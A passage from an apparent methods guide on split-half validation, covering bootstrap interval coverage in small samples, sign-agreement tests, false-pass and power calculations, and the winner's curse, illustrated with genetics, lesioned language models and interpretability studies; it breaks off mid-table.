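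The variation between Ndubuisi's three splits is a sign of this problem. The proportion of genes that agree in sign would have a standard deviation of about 6 points if the genes were independent, but the reported figure is 13.9 points, roughly what ten independent genes would produce. With ten genes, 75% agreement is only about 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Three overlapping splits give a very rough estimate of the variation. The agreement is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the binomial test suggests.

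Geneticists face the same difficulty because people tend to inherit neighbouring DNA variants together. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci* thinned its list to nearly uncorrelated variants (r² below 0.1) to avoid counting the same signal more than once. When thinning would remove too much, a researcher can shuffle the group labels of the held-out patients, keep each patient's gene measurements together, and count the sign agreements again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the proportion of agreements varies by chance, while preserving the correlations between genes.

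With enough nearly independent features, sign agreement can reveal effects too weak to confirm one by one. *Leveraging pleiotropy for joint analysis of genome-wide association studies* compared variants linked to body mass index in two datasets. The replication rate was low, but 378 of 408 variants had effects in the same direction in both. The researchers concluded that the set of variants contained real genetic signal.

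The baseline is 50% only when the criterion is the sign alone. Ndubuisi also tested 2,276 genes in a second cohort of 133 patients, and counted a gene as replicated if it had the same direction and p < 0.05. An unrelated gene would meet this criterion only 2.5% of the time, but 48.6% of the genes met it. However, 2.5% is too low a baseline here, because the second cohort had no images and Ndubuisi used the patients' gene activity to place them in the atlas. Genes will correlate with a position that was partly calculated from them.

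### Signs that are arbitrary

Before comparing directions in the second cohort, Ndubuisi had to align the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. A principal component can point either way, because its reverse describes the data equally well. If a researcher computes it separately in each half, the same real relationship may appear as a correlation of 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. Reversing the second component until the signs match produces agreement even in pure noise, so it does not solve the problem. If many features all follow the same component, one reversal can turn 0% agreement into 100%.

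The solution is to compute the component on the discovery half and apply the same weights to the validation half. If a second dataset needs its own component, the researcher should choose its direction by comparing its weights with the original ones, without looking at the effects under test. Ndubuisi's main ordering of patients avoids the problem by using only each patient's distance from the centre on the first three components. Reversing a component does not change this distance, but patients at opposite ends of a component can have the same distance.

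The sign of a probe, a direction in a model's activity that researchers use to detect a concept, can be ambiguous in the same way. *Anatomy of Post-Training* builds some probes by subtracting the average activity on neutral responses from the average on responses with a trait such as overconfidence. The trait and neutral labels fix the sign, so a positive score means more overconfidence in any half that uses the same probe. If a direction is learned without labels, researchers need an example or another reference from the discovery half to fix its sign.

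Comparisons between two groups also need a fixed order, because "patients minus controls" and "controls minus patients" have opposite signs. Genetic studies can differ in which version of a variant they count, so *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* matched the versions and reversed the signs of effects where necessary before comparing them.

Some quantities, such as distances and absolute differences, cannot be negative. Their estimates from the two halves therefore agree in sign automatically, and a bootstrap interval for them will usually exclude zero even when there is no real effect. A researcher can make zero meaningful by subtracting the value expected by chance, such as 50% for a classifier's accuracy on two equally common categories.

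### When both intervals exclude zero

Matching the sign of an effect is much easier than getting a confidence interval that excludes zero. *Genome-wide rare variant analysis for thousands of phenotypes in over 70,000 exomes* reports 39 significant associations between genes and traits in one cohort, which were then tested in a smaller one. All 39 had the same direction in both cohorts, but in the smaller one only 32 reached p < 0.05, and 18 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

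The sign comparison therefore rejects few additional results under the two-half rule. If an effect is zero and each interval wrongly lies above zero 2.5% of the time and below it 2.5% of the time, both intervals exclude zero in one study in 400. The comparison rejects half of these studies because their signs differ. If the effect is real, the signs differ in a much smaller share of the studies where both intervals exclude zero: 16% at a half-sample z of 0.5, 2% at a z of 1, and 0.01% at a z of 2.

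The two halves should give significant results with opposite signs in at most about one study in 800, provided that the intervals are accurate and the halves estimate the same effect. When this does happen, as with the gender gaps in the conference-review data, the more likely explanation is that the intervals are too narrow.

Both halves can also agree on the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the type S error rate as the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. If r is the probability of a significant result in the right direction and w is the probability of one in the wrong direction, the rate for a single test is w / (w + r). For an effect named in advance that has to pass in both halves, the rate is w² / (w² + r²). At a half-sample z of 0.5, the rate is 9% for one half and 0.9% for both.

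Calculating r and w requires an assumption about the true effect. Gelman and Carlin take it from earlier research, because significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large. They apply this to a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3, but earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. This rises to 40% for a true difference of 0.3 points and 46% for 0.1 points.

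Splitting this sample would not have fixed the study. With a true difference of 1 point, about 12% of results that passed in both halves would have the wrong sign, compared with 19% without the split, but only about one study in 540 would pass at all. With a true difference of 0.1 points, 45% would have the wrong sign, almost the same as without the split. For stronger effects, sign errors are not a practical concern. Gelman and Carlin calculate a type S (wrong sign) rate of about one in a million when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a single test an 80% chance of detecting it.

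Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that type S errors add nothing to existing concepts. In his view, they only rule out an effect of exactly zero, and the resulting probabilities equal the false-positive rate of a directional test or the false discovery rate. Gelman replies in the same post that the idea helps researchers understand what happens when they select results for significance. He rarely selects results this way in his own work, but he recommends the calculation to those who do. The calculation is relevant to the two-half rule because the rule selects for significance twice, but the answer depends strongly on the assumed effect, as the sex-ratio example shows.

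*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. Under the two-half rule, both intervals would then have to lie beyond that value on the same side. In case A of the layer 7 example, where the intervals began at 1.8 and 1.0, the effect would pass if the smallest fall that mattered were 0.5 points, but fail if it were 1.5. Researchers would still have to decide what size of effect matters, but would no longer have to guess the true effect size.

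## The bootstrap interval in each half

The sign comparison rejects few results by itself, so whether a result passes the two-half rule depends mostly on the two intervals. When the halves are small, percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow and exclude zero more often than they should.

In case A of the layer 7 example, disabling the layer lowered the model's score on the ten validation prompts by 2, 7, −2, 5, 1, 4, 8, −1, 5 and 1 points, an average of 3.0.

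1. Draw ten of these values at random, with replacement. One resample might be 5, 2, 1, 8, −2, 5, 1, 1, 7 and 4, which leaves out the −1.
2. Compute the mean of the resample, in this case 3.2.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
4. Take the 250th-lowest and the 250th-highest mean as the ends of the interval.

The 10,000 means have a standard deviation of 1.0, which is the bootstrap standard error. They are roughly normally distributed, so the interval is close to 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.0, or 1.0 to 5.0.

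### Why the interval is too narrow

A t interval, the textbook interval for a mean, runs from 0.6 to 5.4 on the same ten values. It differs from the bootstrap interval partly because its standard error is larger. The bootstrap treats the ten values as the whole population, so it divides the sum of squared distances from the mean, 100, by 10 to get the variance. The textbook formula divides by 9 because a sample's values lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The standard error is then 1.05, compared with 1.00 for the bootstrap.

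The t interval also allows for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between prompts from ten values. It extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean. The percentile interval extends about 1.96, which would be enough only if the researcher already knew the true standard deviation.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates what this does to coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A nominal 95% interval should miss 5% of the time. For the mean of normally distributed data, doubling his one-sided error rates gives the following:

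| Units in the half | Width compared with the t interval | Share of intervals that miss the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 15% |
| 10 | 82% | 10% |
| 20 | 91% | 7% |
| 40 | 96% | 6% |

The t distribution confirms these figures. In a half of ten units, the interval wrongly excludes zero when the t statistic is more than 1.96 × √(9/10) = 1.86 from zero. This happens 9.6% of the time, about twice as often as the researcher expects. Real percentile intervals do slightly worse, because a small sample can be skewed by chance, which shifts the interval.

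Hesterberg's example also has ten units. A student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and found an average of 9.21 minutes. The bootstrap percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, while the t interval is 8.21 to 10.21.

Resampling within groups makes the intervals narrower still, because the amount by which the bootstrap underestimates the standard error then depends on the size of each group. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare fraud with only two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been about 30% too small. If a researcher stratifies a half of ten patients by severity and resamples the five severe and five milder cases separately, the standard error is 11% too small instead of 5%.

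One remedy is Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which keeps more of the bootstrap distribution. With ten units, it runs from the 0.86th to the 99.14th percentile instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. In case A this gives 0.6 to 5.4, the same as the t interval. Coverage improves greatly in small samples but remains poor with five units.

### BCa and studentised intervals

Skewed data cause a different error. Suppose the falls in score had been 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12. The mean is again 3.0, but it depends heavily on one prompt. Hesterberg explains why a good interval should extend further above the mean than below it, even though distrust of the 12 might seem a reason to do the opposite. If large values are rare, many samples will contain too few of them, and in those samples both the mean and the standard error are too small. The percentile interval does extend further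 above the mean, but not far enough. In one of his examples, an accurate 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it, while the percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same bootstrap estimates but cuts them at different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of bootstrap estimates that fall below the original estimate, and is zero when that share is one half. The acceleration a reflects how the standard error changes with the true value, and for a mean it depends on how skewed the data are. The new cut-off is:

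Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end, and Φ converts the result into a percentile of the normal distribution. For the ten skewed prompts, z₀ is about 0.10 and a is about 0.11. These values move the cut-offs to roughly the 8th and 99.7th percentiles and change the interval from about 1.5–5.2 to about 1.7–6.4.

In case A, the values are symmetrical around 3.0, so both of BCa's corrections are zero and the interval is still 1.0 to 5.0. BCa does not correct for the small standard error or the uncertain standard deviation, so using it does not ensure that the intervals are wide enough for a half of ten. In the skewed example, BCa even moves the lower end further from zero.

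The studentised bootstrap, also called the bootstrap t, addresses both skew and width. For each resample, the researcher also computes the standard error, and then:

t* = (resample mean − original mean) / resample standard error

The resample in step 1 has a mean of 3.2 and a standard error of 0.99, so its t* is 0.2. After thousands of resamples, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* replace −1.96 and 1.96:

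lower end = mean − (97.5th percentile of t*) × standard error

upper end = mean − (2.5th percentile of t*) × standard error

Because the standard error varies from resample to resample, these percentiles usually lie further from zero than 1.96, which widens the interval. The method needs a standard error for every resample, which is easy to compute for a mean but harder for many other statistics. It is also unstable when the values in a resample are nearly identical, because dividing by a tiny standard error makes t* very large.

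### Binary outcomes, correlations and medians

Suppose disabling a layer makes the model answer all ten prompts wrongly. Every resample also contains ten wrong answers, so the bootstrap interval for the error rate runs from 100% to 100%. But if disabling the layer caused errors on only 80% of prompts in general, all ten answers would still be wrong 11% of the time. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, gives a more sensible range of 72% to 100%.

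In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Wilson intervals when they tested whether changing a language model's internal activity could correct its failures to recognise medical emergencies. One method corrected none of 79 missed emergencies. A bootstrap interval for its success rate would have run from 0% to 0%, but the Wilson interval extends to 4.6%.

An interval can also mislead when most, but not all, of the values are identical. Suppose the researcher records whether disabling a layer turns a correct answer into a wrong one (1), does the reverse (−1) or changes nothing (0). If four of the ten prompts score 1 and the other six score 0, only 0.6% of resamples contain no 1s, so the percentile interval excludes zero. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time, and it would take six changes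 to bring that probability below 5%.

If only two of ten stroke patients have damage in a region, 11% of resamples contain neither of them, so every damage value is zero and any correlation with damage is undefined. With five patients, about one resample in ten contains only two different people. Two points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1 or −1 unless the two people share a value. These artificial values easily fill the outer 2.5% of the distribution and so set the ends of the interval.

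A bootstrap median can take only a few values, because it depends on the one or two middle values of each resample. In case A the median and mean are both 3, but 2.7% of all possible resamples have a median of zero or less. This is so close to the 2.5% cutoff that whether the interval excludes zero can depend on which resamples are drawn. It would exclude zero in more than a third of runs with 1,000 resamples and in about 15% of runs with 10,000. Hesterberg considers percentile intervals for medians reasonable even though the bootstrap distribution is irregular. An exact interval for the median of ten values runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest, which is −1 to 7 in case A.

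### Resampling the unit that the claim is about

The bootstrap, like the split, should use the unit that the claim is about. For a claim about patients, the researcher should resample whole patients and keep all of each patient's sessions.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, report the same effect for several units. They "lesioned" five small language models by setting to zero some or all of the weights in one component of either a layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, or its feed-forward network, which processes each word position separately. Another model checked the lesioned models' answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia, such as unclear meaning or repetition. The effect is the distance between the symptom rates after the two kinds of lesion, calculated as the square root of the sum of the 21 squared differences.

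| Unit | Number | Distance in percentage points (95% interval) | Units that agree with the overall pattern | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of model, layer and severity | 360 | 3.73 (2.45 to 5.66) | not given | 0.0004 |
| Combination of model and prompt | 97 | 4.25 (2.55 to 8.75) | 77 of 97 | not given |
| Severity of the lesion | 4 | 3.28 (1.64 to 5.98) | 4 of 4 | not given |
| Model | 5 | 3.93 (none) | 5 of 5 | 0.091 |
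| Model family | 3 | 3.64 (none) | 3 of 3 | 0.333 |

The distance hardly changes, but the evidence for it looks very different. The 360 combinations come from only 90 layers in five models, with each layer lesioned at four severities. They support a claim about these models, but a claim about language models in general rests on at most five units. Roll and colleagues describe the results for models and families as consistent in direction but underpowered.

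The effect is a distance, so none of the intervals could have included zero, and the p-values are more informative. They come from a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the difference between the two kinds of lesion in each unit and counts how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one. Five models allow only 32 patterns of reversal. The original pattern and its opposite always give the observed distance, so p cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Many researchers add one to both counts, which raises the minimum to 3/33, or 0.091. This is the value in the table, so the five models agreed as strongly as the test could detect. The 0.333 for three families is also the minimum, 3/9.

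The interval for severities is about 35% wider than the one for the 360 combinations, but it is still less reliable. A percentile interval for the mean of four normally distributed values misses the true mean about 19% of the time. The researchers also chose the severities (25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weights) as fixed steps rather than sampling them at random.

The change of unit matters more in Roll and colleagues' comparison with human speech. The lesioned models showed repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers 15.8 percentage points more often than the human texts did. With 6,000 human texts and 112,426 model outputs, treating every text as independent would give a standard error of at most half a point. Roll and colleagues instead resampled the 30 collections of human texts and the five models. The interval ran from 2.2 points less often in the models to 41.3 points more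 often, because a few models accounted for most of the difference.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) also resampled their data in more than one way. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The researchers trained models to keep a secret word, asked four oracles to name it, and compared ways of measuring how confident an oracle was. Each oracle answered 6,000 times, once for every combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts given to the secret-keeping model and three questions asked of the oracle.

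The main intervals resample the 6,000 answers as if they were independent, but all 300 answers about one secret word come from the same secret-keeping model, and accuracy varied about tenfold between words. On the forced-choice measure, which scores only the 20 candidate words, one oracle had an AUROC (the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one) of 0.940, with an interval from 0.934 to 0.946.

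Torrielli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in two ways. First, they drew 20 secret words with replacement and kept all 300 answers for each. Second, they drew words, prompts and questions together, also with replacement, and used every combination. Each main comparison between methods came out the same way in at least 99.8% of resamples when they resampled only words and 98% when they resampled all three. This is good evidence for the ranking, at least for words and prompts like these. It does not justify the narrow interval around 0.940, since they give no intervals for individual scores under either scheme. With only three questions, one combined resample in nine contains a single question three times, so the study cannot show much about how other wordings would perform.

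In their results, one oracle answered "100" almost every time it was asked how confident it was on a scale of 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.500, with an interval from 0.500 to 0.500. This zero-width interval is correct in that a constant score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones in any resample, but it does not show how the oracle would perform if new prompts led it to vary its answers.

### Turns within a conversation

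Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how many findings depend on using the wrong unit, then checked which held up in new conversations. The data were 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbot services, with 11,639 pairs of user message and reply. For each pair, Schessl calculated 66 metrics, such as how far the topic had moved since the last message, and correlated them with three labels for manipulative replies. Another language model had assigned the labels.

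Successive turns resemble each other, and some metrics carry earlier values forward by design. If ρ is the correlation between one turn's value and the next, a standard approximation for the number of independent observations is:

effective number = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Running totals had a ρ of 0.928, which reduces the effective sample size from 11,639 turns to about 435. Schessl combined this correction with a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations 2,000 times for each finding, and kept a finding only if it was significant at the 5% level under both the correction and the bootstrap.

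Treating turns as independent and correcting only for the number of tests gave 81 significant associations, of which 47 survived and 34 (42%) did not. Survival did not depend on ρ alone. All three findings for rolling averages survived despite a ρ of 0.91, because the effects were large, while both findings for a compression measure failed even though ρ was only 0.11.

Schessl set aside the last 50 conversations and recorded a plan for testing them before anyone labelled them. In the other 152, 74 associations were significant when turns were treated as independent, and 44 of these remained significant after the correction. In the held-out conversations, 25 of those 44 (57%) were again significant in the same direction after correction, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that had failed the correction.

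The correction therefore helped to identify findings that would replicate. However, stronger effects are more likely both to survive a correction and to replicate, so a stricter threshold without clustering might have achieved part of the same improvement. The gap between 57% and 30% is about 2.3 standard errors if the 74 findings are independent, but they share conversations and many of the metrics are related. Failing the correction does not make a finding false, since 30% of the 30 findings that failed it replicated, and only about one would be expected to if none were real.

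Effects were a median of 23% smaller in the held-out conversations. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select findings for being significant, but manipulative turns also made up only 9% of the held-out set, compared with 29% of the exploratory set. A correlation with a yes/no label weakens as the label becomes rarer. If the difference between manipulative and other turns had stayed the same in standard deviations, this change alone would have reduced a small correlation by about 37%. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how much selection had inflated the original estimates.

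Resampling conversations supports claims about other conversations with similar users. Five users are too few to support a claim about users in general, however many turns they contribute.

### Choosing an interval for a small half

Hesterberg recommends 1,000 resamples for a rough interval and at least 10,000 when accuracy matters. With 1,000, the lower end depends on about 25 estimates, and that number varies by about 5 either way from run to run. With 10,000, it depends on about 250, which varies by about 16. More resamples make the result easier to reproduce, but they add no information about new patients or prompts and do not correct the interval's narrowness.

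For a mean or an average difference, the t interval is a better default than the percentile bootstrap in small halves. Researchers often use the bootstrap because a sample is small, which Hesterberg considers backward. Even with exponential data, which are strongly skewed, he finds the t interval more accurate than the percentile interval in samples of up to 34 units. The expanded percentile interval is more accurate than the t interval for such data from seven units upwards. None of these methods fully corrects for skew. Hesterberg argues that the customary 30 units are too few for accurate t intervals with skewed data, and suggests 5,000 instead.

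Permutation tests avoid estimating a standard error. The two-half rule requires only that zero be excluded, so a permutation test at the 5% level can replace the interval, although the researcher should still report an interval to show how large the effect might be. For case A, a sign-flip test randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's fall in score. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, 32 give a mean at least as far from zero as 3.0, so p is 0.031 and the result still passes. The test assumes that, without a real effect, falls and rises of the same size are equally likely. For a correlation, the researcher can shuffle the naming scores among the patients instead.

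A two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach the 5% level with five units, and with six it does so only if all six effects point the same way. No decision should therefore rest on an interval from five or fewer units, because it would depend on assumptions about the distribution that cannot be checked with so few values. A reasonable minimum is ten independent units in each half, with a t interval, an expanded percentile interval or a permutation test. An ordinary percentile interval becomes acceptable at about 20 units, if the values are not strongly skewed or mostly identical.

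## False passes, missed effects and inflated estimates

The error rates of the two-half rule follow from those of the intervals in each half. Suppose the halves are independent and the 95% intervals are accurate. If the true effect is zero, each interval lies above zero 2.5% of the time and below it 2.5% of the time, so the probability of a pass is:

0.025² + 0.025² = 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125

The two-half rule gives one false pass in 800 tests. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar criterion to new drugs, normally requiring two trials that are each significant at the 2.5% level in the direction of a benefit. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) gives the false-positive rate for this criterion as 0.025², or 0.000625. The two-half rule's rate is twice as high because it accepts agreement in either direction.

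### False passes among many features

A false-pass rate of 0.00125 is very strict for a single effect named in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests would allow the same error rate per test, since 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. A researcher can test up to about 40 features in both halves and keep the chance of any false pass below 5%. With 100 independent features unrelated to the outcome, the chance is 12%.

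A sparse autoencoder might have 16,000 features. If none has an effect, about 20 will pass on average, though the number varies more if the features are correlated. If 100 of the features do have an effect, and each has a 50% chance of being significant in a given half, about 25 of them will pass along with 20 that have no effect, so nearly half of the reported features will be false. Using 99.75% intervals in each half would lower the chance of any false pass to 5%, but small halves rarely allow accurate intervals at that level.

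In the sequential use, the size of the search hardly affects the false-pass rate. The search almost guarantees that the discovery interval excludes zero, so the false-pass rate is the 2.5% risk at the validation step, which is 20 times the rate for an effect named in advance. The rate rises only if the researcher carries several candidates forward. With 20 independent and irrelevant candidates, at least one passes 40% of the time, so the validation half needs a correction for 20 tests. The number of candidates carried forward is easy to establish, even if nobody kept track of the analyses in the discovery half.

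The two-half rule compounds the errors of percentile bootstrap intervals in small halves. With ten units in each half, an interval wrongly excludes zero 9.6% of the time, so the false-pass rate is 0.096² / 2, or 0.0046, almost four times the nominal rate. The table gives the corresponding figures for normally distributed data.

| Units in each half | False-pass rate for one effect tested in both halves | Expected false passes among 16,000 features | False-pass rate for one candidate at validation |
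|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 190 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.0046 | 73 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41 | 3.6% |
| Accurate intervals | 0.00125 | 20 | 2.5% |

### How many real effects the rule misses

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For example, if a full-sample test at the 5% level would detect an effect 80% of the time, its power for that effect is 80%.

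1. For 80% power, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero in the full sample.
2. The standard error in each half is √2 times as large, so the half-sample z is 2.80 / √2 = 1.98.
3. The interval in one half excludes zero when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This happens 51% of the time.
4. Both intervals exclude zero 0.51² = 26% of the time.

The two-half rule misses about three-quarters of such effects. To pass 80% of the time, an effect needs 89% power (√0.8) in each half. This requires a half-sample z of 3.21 instead of 1.98, and so (3.21 / 1.98)² = 2.6 times as many units. A study designed for 40 patients would need about 105.

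Most of this loss of power comes from the strictness of the rule. A full-sample test with the same error rate of 0.00125 requires an estimate at least 3.23 standard errors from zero, and would detect the effect only 34% of the time. It would need 2.1 times the original sample to reach 80% power, while the two-half rule needs 2.6 times, so splitting by itself raises the required sample by about a quarter. At 2.6 times the original sample, the full-sample test has about 90% power.

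| Power of a full-sample test at the 5% level | Power in one half | Chance of passing in both halves | Power of a full-sample test with an error rate of 0.00125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 34% |
| 90% | 63% | 40% | 51% |
| 99% | 86% | 74% | 86% |

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a test has 99% power on the whole dataset but 87% on each 250-record half. If the test had to detect the effect in both halves, its power would be 76%.

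In case B of the layer 7 example, a t test on all 20 prompts gives p = 0.005, so the effect would also fail a full-sample test as strict as the two-half rule.

Splitting also wastes information, because the result depends only on whether each half crossed a threshold. Held (2019), in *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings*, points out that two trials with one-sided p-values of 0.024 pass the two-trials rule, while a pair with 0.026 and 0.001 fails. Yet the failing pair contains more evidence. If the trials are the same size, its combined z is 3.56, compared with 2.80 for the passing pair.

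In his later paper, Held recommends Edgington's method as a compromise. It adds the two one-sided p-values and accepts the effect if the sum is at most 0.035. The false-positive rate is the same as under the two-trials rule, but a strong result in one trial can make up for a slightly weak result in the other. This raised power by 3 to 5 percentage points in his simulations. Case B would still fail, because the validation half alone has a one-sided p-value of about 0.12.

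Pooling the data gives more power. When each of two trials has 80% power, Held finds that the two-trials rule succeeds 64% of the time and a pooled test with the same false-positive rate 77% of the time. He still considers pooling less suitable for drug approval, because very strong results in one trial can outweigh little or no effect in the other. Regulators also value two trials with different designs because the same flaw is unlikely to affect both. These arguments have less force for random halves, which share a design and come from one population. Held notes that the pooled test is optimal for detecting an effect when two trials have the same size and true effect, as random halves do.

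### Joint analysis or replication

When it was expensive to measure hundreds of thousands of DNA variants in thousands of people, geneticists often measured all the variants in part of the sample and only the most promising ones in the rest. The standard analysis treated this second stage as a replication study and tested it alone. Skol and colleagues, in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), showed that analysing both stages together almost always gives more power, even though the joint analysis needs a stricter threshold and even when effect sizes differ between the stages. They recommend it especially when at least 30% of the sample is in the first stage and at least 1% of the variants go on to the second.

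The advantage comes from using more information from the first stage. A joint analysis takes account of how strong each association was in that stage, whereas a replication analysis uses only the fact that the association crossed a threshold (*Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, 2010).

Testing candidates on all the data, rather than only on the validation half, can make a real effect much easier to detect. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 independent features, one of which has a real effect with a full-sample z of 5. About 50 irrelevant features will be significant in the discovery half. To keep the chance of a false positive near 5%, the researcher can test the candidates in the validation half at a one-sided level of 0.001. The real effect passes both steps 63% of the time. If the researcher instead tests the same candidates on all the data at a level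 of 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.00005, the real effect passes 81% of the time, with about the same risk of a false positive.

This kind of pooling does not reintroduce selection bias, because its threshold corrects for all 1,000 features. In case B, the researcher chose layer 7 from 12, so the p-value of 0.005 from all 20 prompts has to be multiplied by 12. This gives 0.06, so layer 7 narrowly fails the joint analysis as well.

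The correction works only if the researcher knows how many analyses to count. Suppose someone tries 500 independent analyses of data with no real effects, but remembers only 40 and sets the threshold at 0.05 / 40. The chance that at least one of the 500 passes is 46%. If the researcher had split the data and carried one result forward to the second half, the chance of a false pass would have been 2.5%. This is the strongest argument for splitting in exploratory work that has no complete record of the analyses tried.

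When the researcher can list the alternative analyses, a full-sample correction can lose less power than Bonferroni. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) proposes taking the smallest p-value from all the analyses tried and comparing it with the smallest p-values that arise when there is no effect. Shuffling the data can generate these while preserving the similarity between analyses, so 20 near-identical analyses require a much smaller correction than 20 unrelated ones. The researcher can then report the most convincing analysis without raising the false-positive rate. The paper treats the choice between this method and splitting the data as partly a matter of perspective, since both reduce power, and suggests that comparing their power might settle it.

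Splitting a sample can have more power than a plan written before seeing any data when researchers do not know in advance which hypotheses to test. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose that an independent third party divide the data and hold back the test sample until a journal has accepted the paper. In their simulations, this method detected more effects than such a plan, mainly because the plan often left out relevant hypotheses. But they advise against their method when treatment is so expensive that the sample has to be small. Many patient studies and some studies of model internals have the same limitation.

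Exploration can also remove hypotheses that have little chance of success. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) gives a simulated example with 500 matched pairs and 100 outcomes, only one of which the treatment affects. A third of the pairs is almost always enough to identify the right outcome, which can then be tested on the remaining two-thirds without a correction for the other 99. Because the tests in this example allow for a strong hidden bias, most of the outcomes had no realistic chance of reaching significance, but a Bonferroni correction would still have made the significance threshold stricter to account for them.

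In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, cross-screening, which uses each half of the data to plan the analysis of the other, had less power than Bonferroni for one or ten hypotheses and more for 100 to 500. The exploratory part can be smaller than half the data. They cite a study that used only 10% for planning, but that 10% contained about 13,800 pairs. In a study of 40 patients, 10% is four people, too few to be much help in choosing a brain region.

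### Why passing estimates are too large

An effect of moderate size passes more easily when noise exaggerates it. Suppose disabling a layer lowers a model's score by 2 points on average, and the standard error in each half is 1 point. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 points to pass, which happens about half the time. The estimates that pass average 2.8 points, so they overstate the effect by about 40%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If z is the half-sample z, and wrong-sign results are rare enough to ignore, then:

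average passing estimate = true effect + standard error × φ(z − 1.96) / Φ(z − 1.96)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the relative overstatement increases as power falls. At 80% power in each half, the overstatement is 12%. At 13%, the median power of the clinical trials in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), significant estimates are about 2.9 times the true effect. van Zwet and Cator also show that confidence intervals around significant estimates have less than their nominal coverage when power is below 50%. A narrow interval in a passing half may therefore exclude the true effect more often than its nominal confidence level implies.

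When both halves must pass, each half's estimate is 40% too large on average, so averaging the two leaves the same inflation. A significant result from a full-sample test at the 5% level would overstate the same effect by only 12%. The difference is again mostly because the split-half criterion is stricter, since a full-sample test with an error rate of 0.00125 would overstate the effect by 39%.

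In the sequential use, the validation estimate is unbiased as long as the researcher reports it whether or not it passes. The choice of layer or region depended only on the discovery half, so noise in the validation half is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Reporting only the effects that passed in both halves inflates the validation estimates, because each one had to clear a threshold. The same happens if the researcher reports every result but journals publish only the passes.

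Readers should therefore expect the validation estimate to be smaller than the discovery estimate. If each half has 50% power, a validation estimate that is reported whether or not it passes will be smaller than a passing discovery estimate three times out of four, even if the true effect is the same in both. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) makes this point about a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The effect was smaller the second time in 83% of cases, but selection for significance could produce such a figure without any change in the true effects.

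*The projack* discusses ten DNA variants associated with psoriasis, chosen from 480,000 in a study of 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls. All ten associations were weaker in a replication with 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. Selecting the top-ranked variants would have inflated the original estimates even without a significance threshold. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* distinguishes this ranking bias from selection bias.

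Joint analysis is therefore better suited to testing an effect than to measuring it. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* says that strictly separating discovery from replication reduces power, but that combining them leaves the estimates biased by the discovery data. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, combine both datasets and adjust the estimate for how the researcher ranked and selected the variants. Their estimator is unbiased and more precise than one based on the replication data alone. But it needs an explicit selection rule, so after months of informal exploration, only the validation half can provide an unbiased estimate.

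### What a fail means

The 80% example also shows that we can conclude little from a fail. The table assumes that the researcher named the effect in advance and tested it in both halves.

| Result | Real effect with 80% full-sample power | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both intervals exclude zero on the same side (pass) | 26% | 0.1% |
| Same sign, but one interval includes zero (fail) | 48% | 5% |
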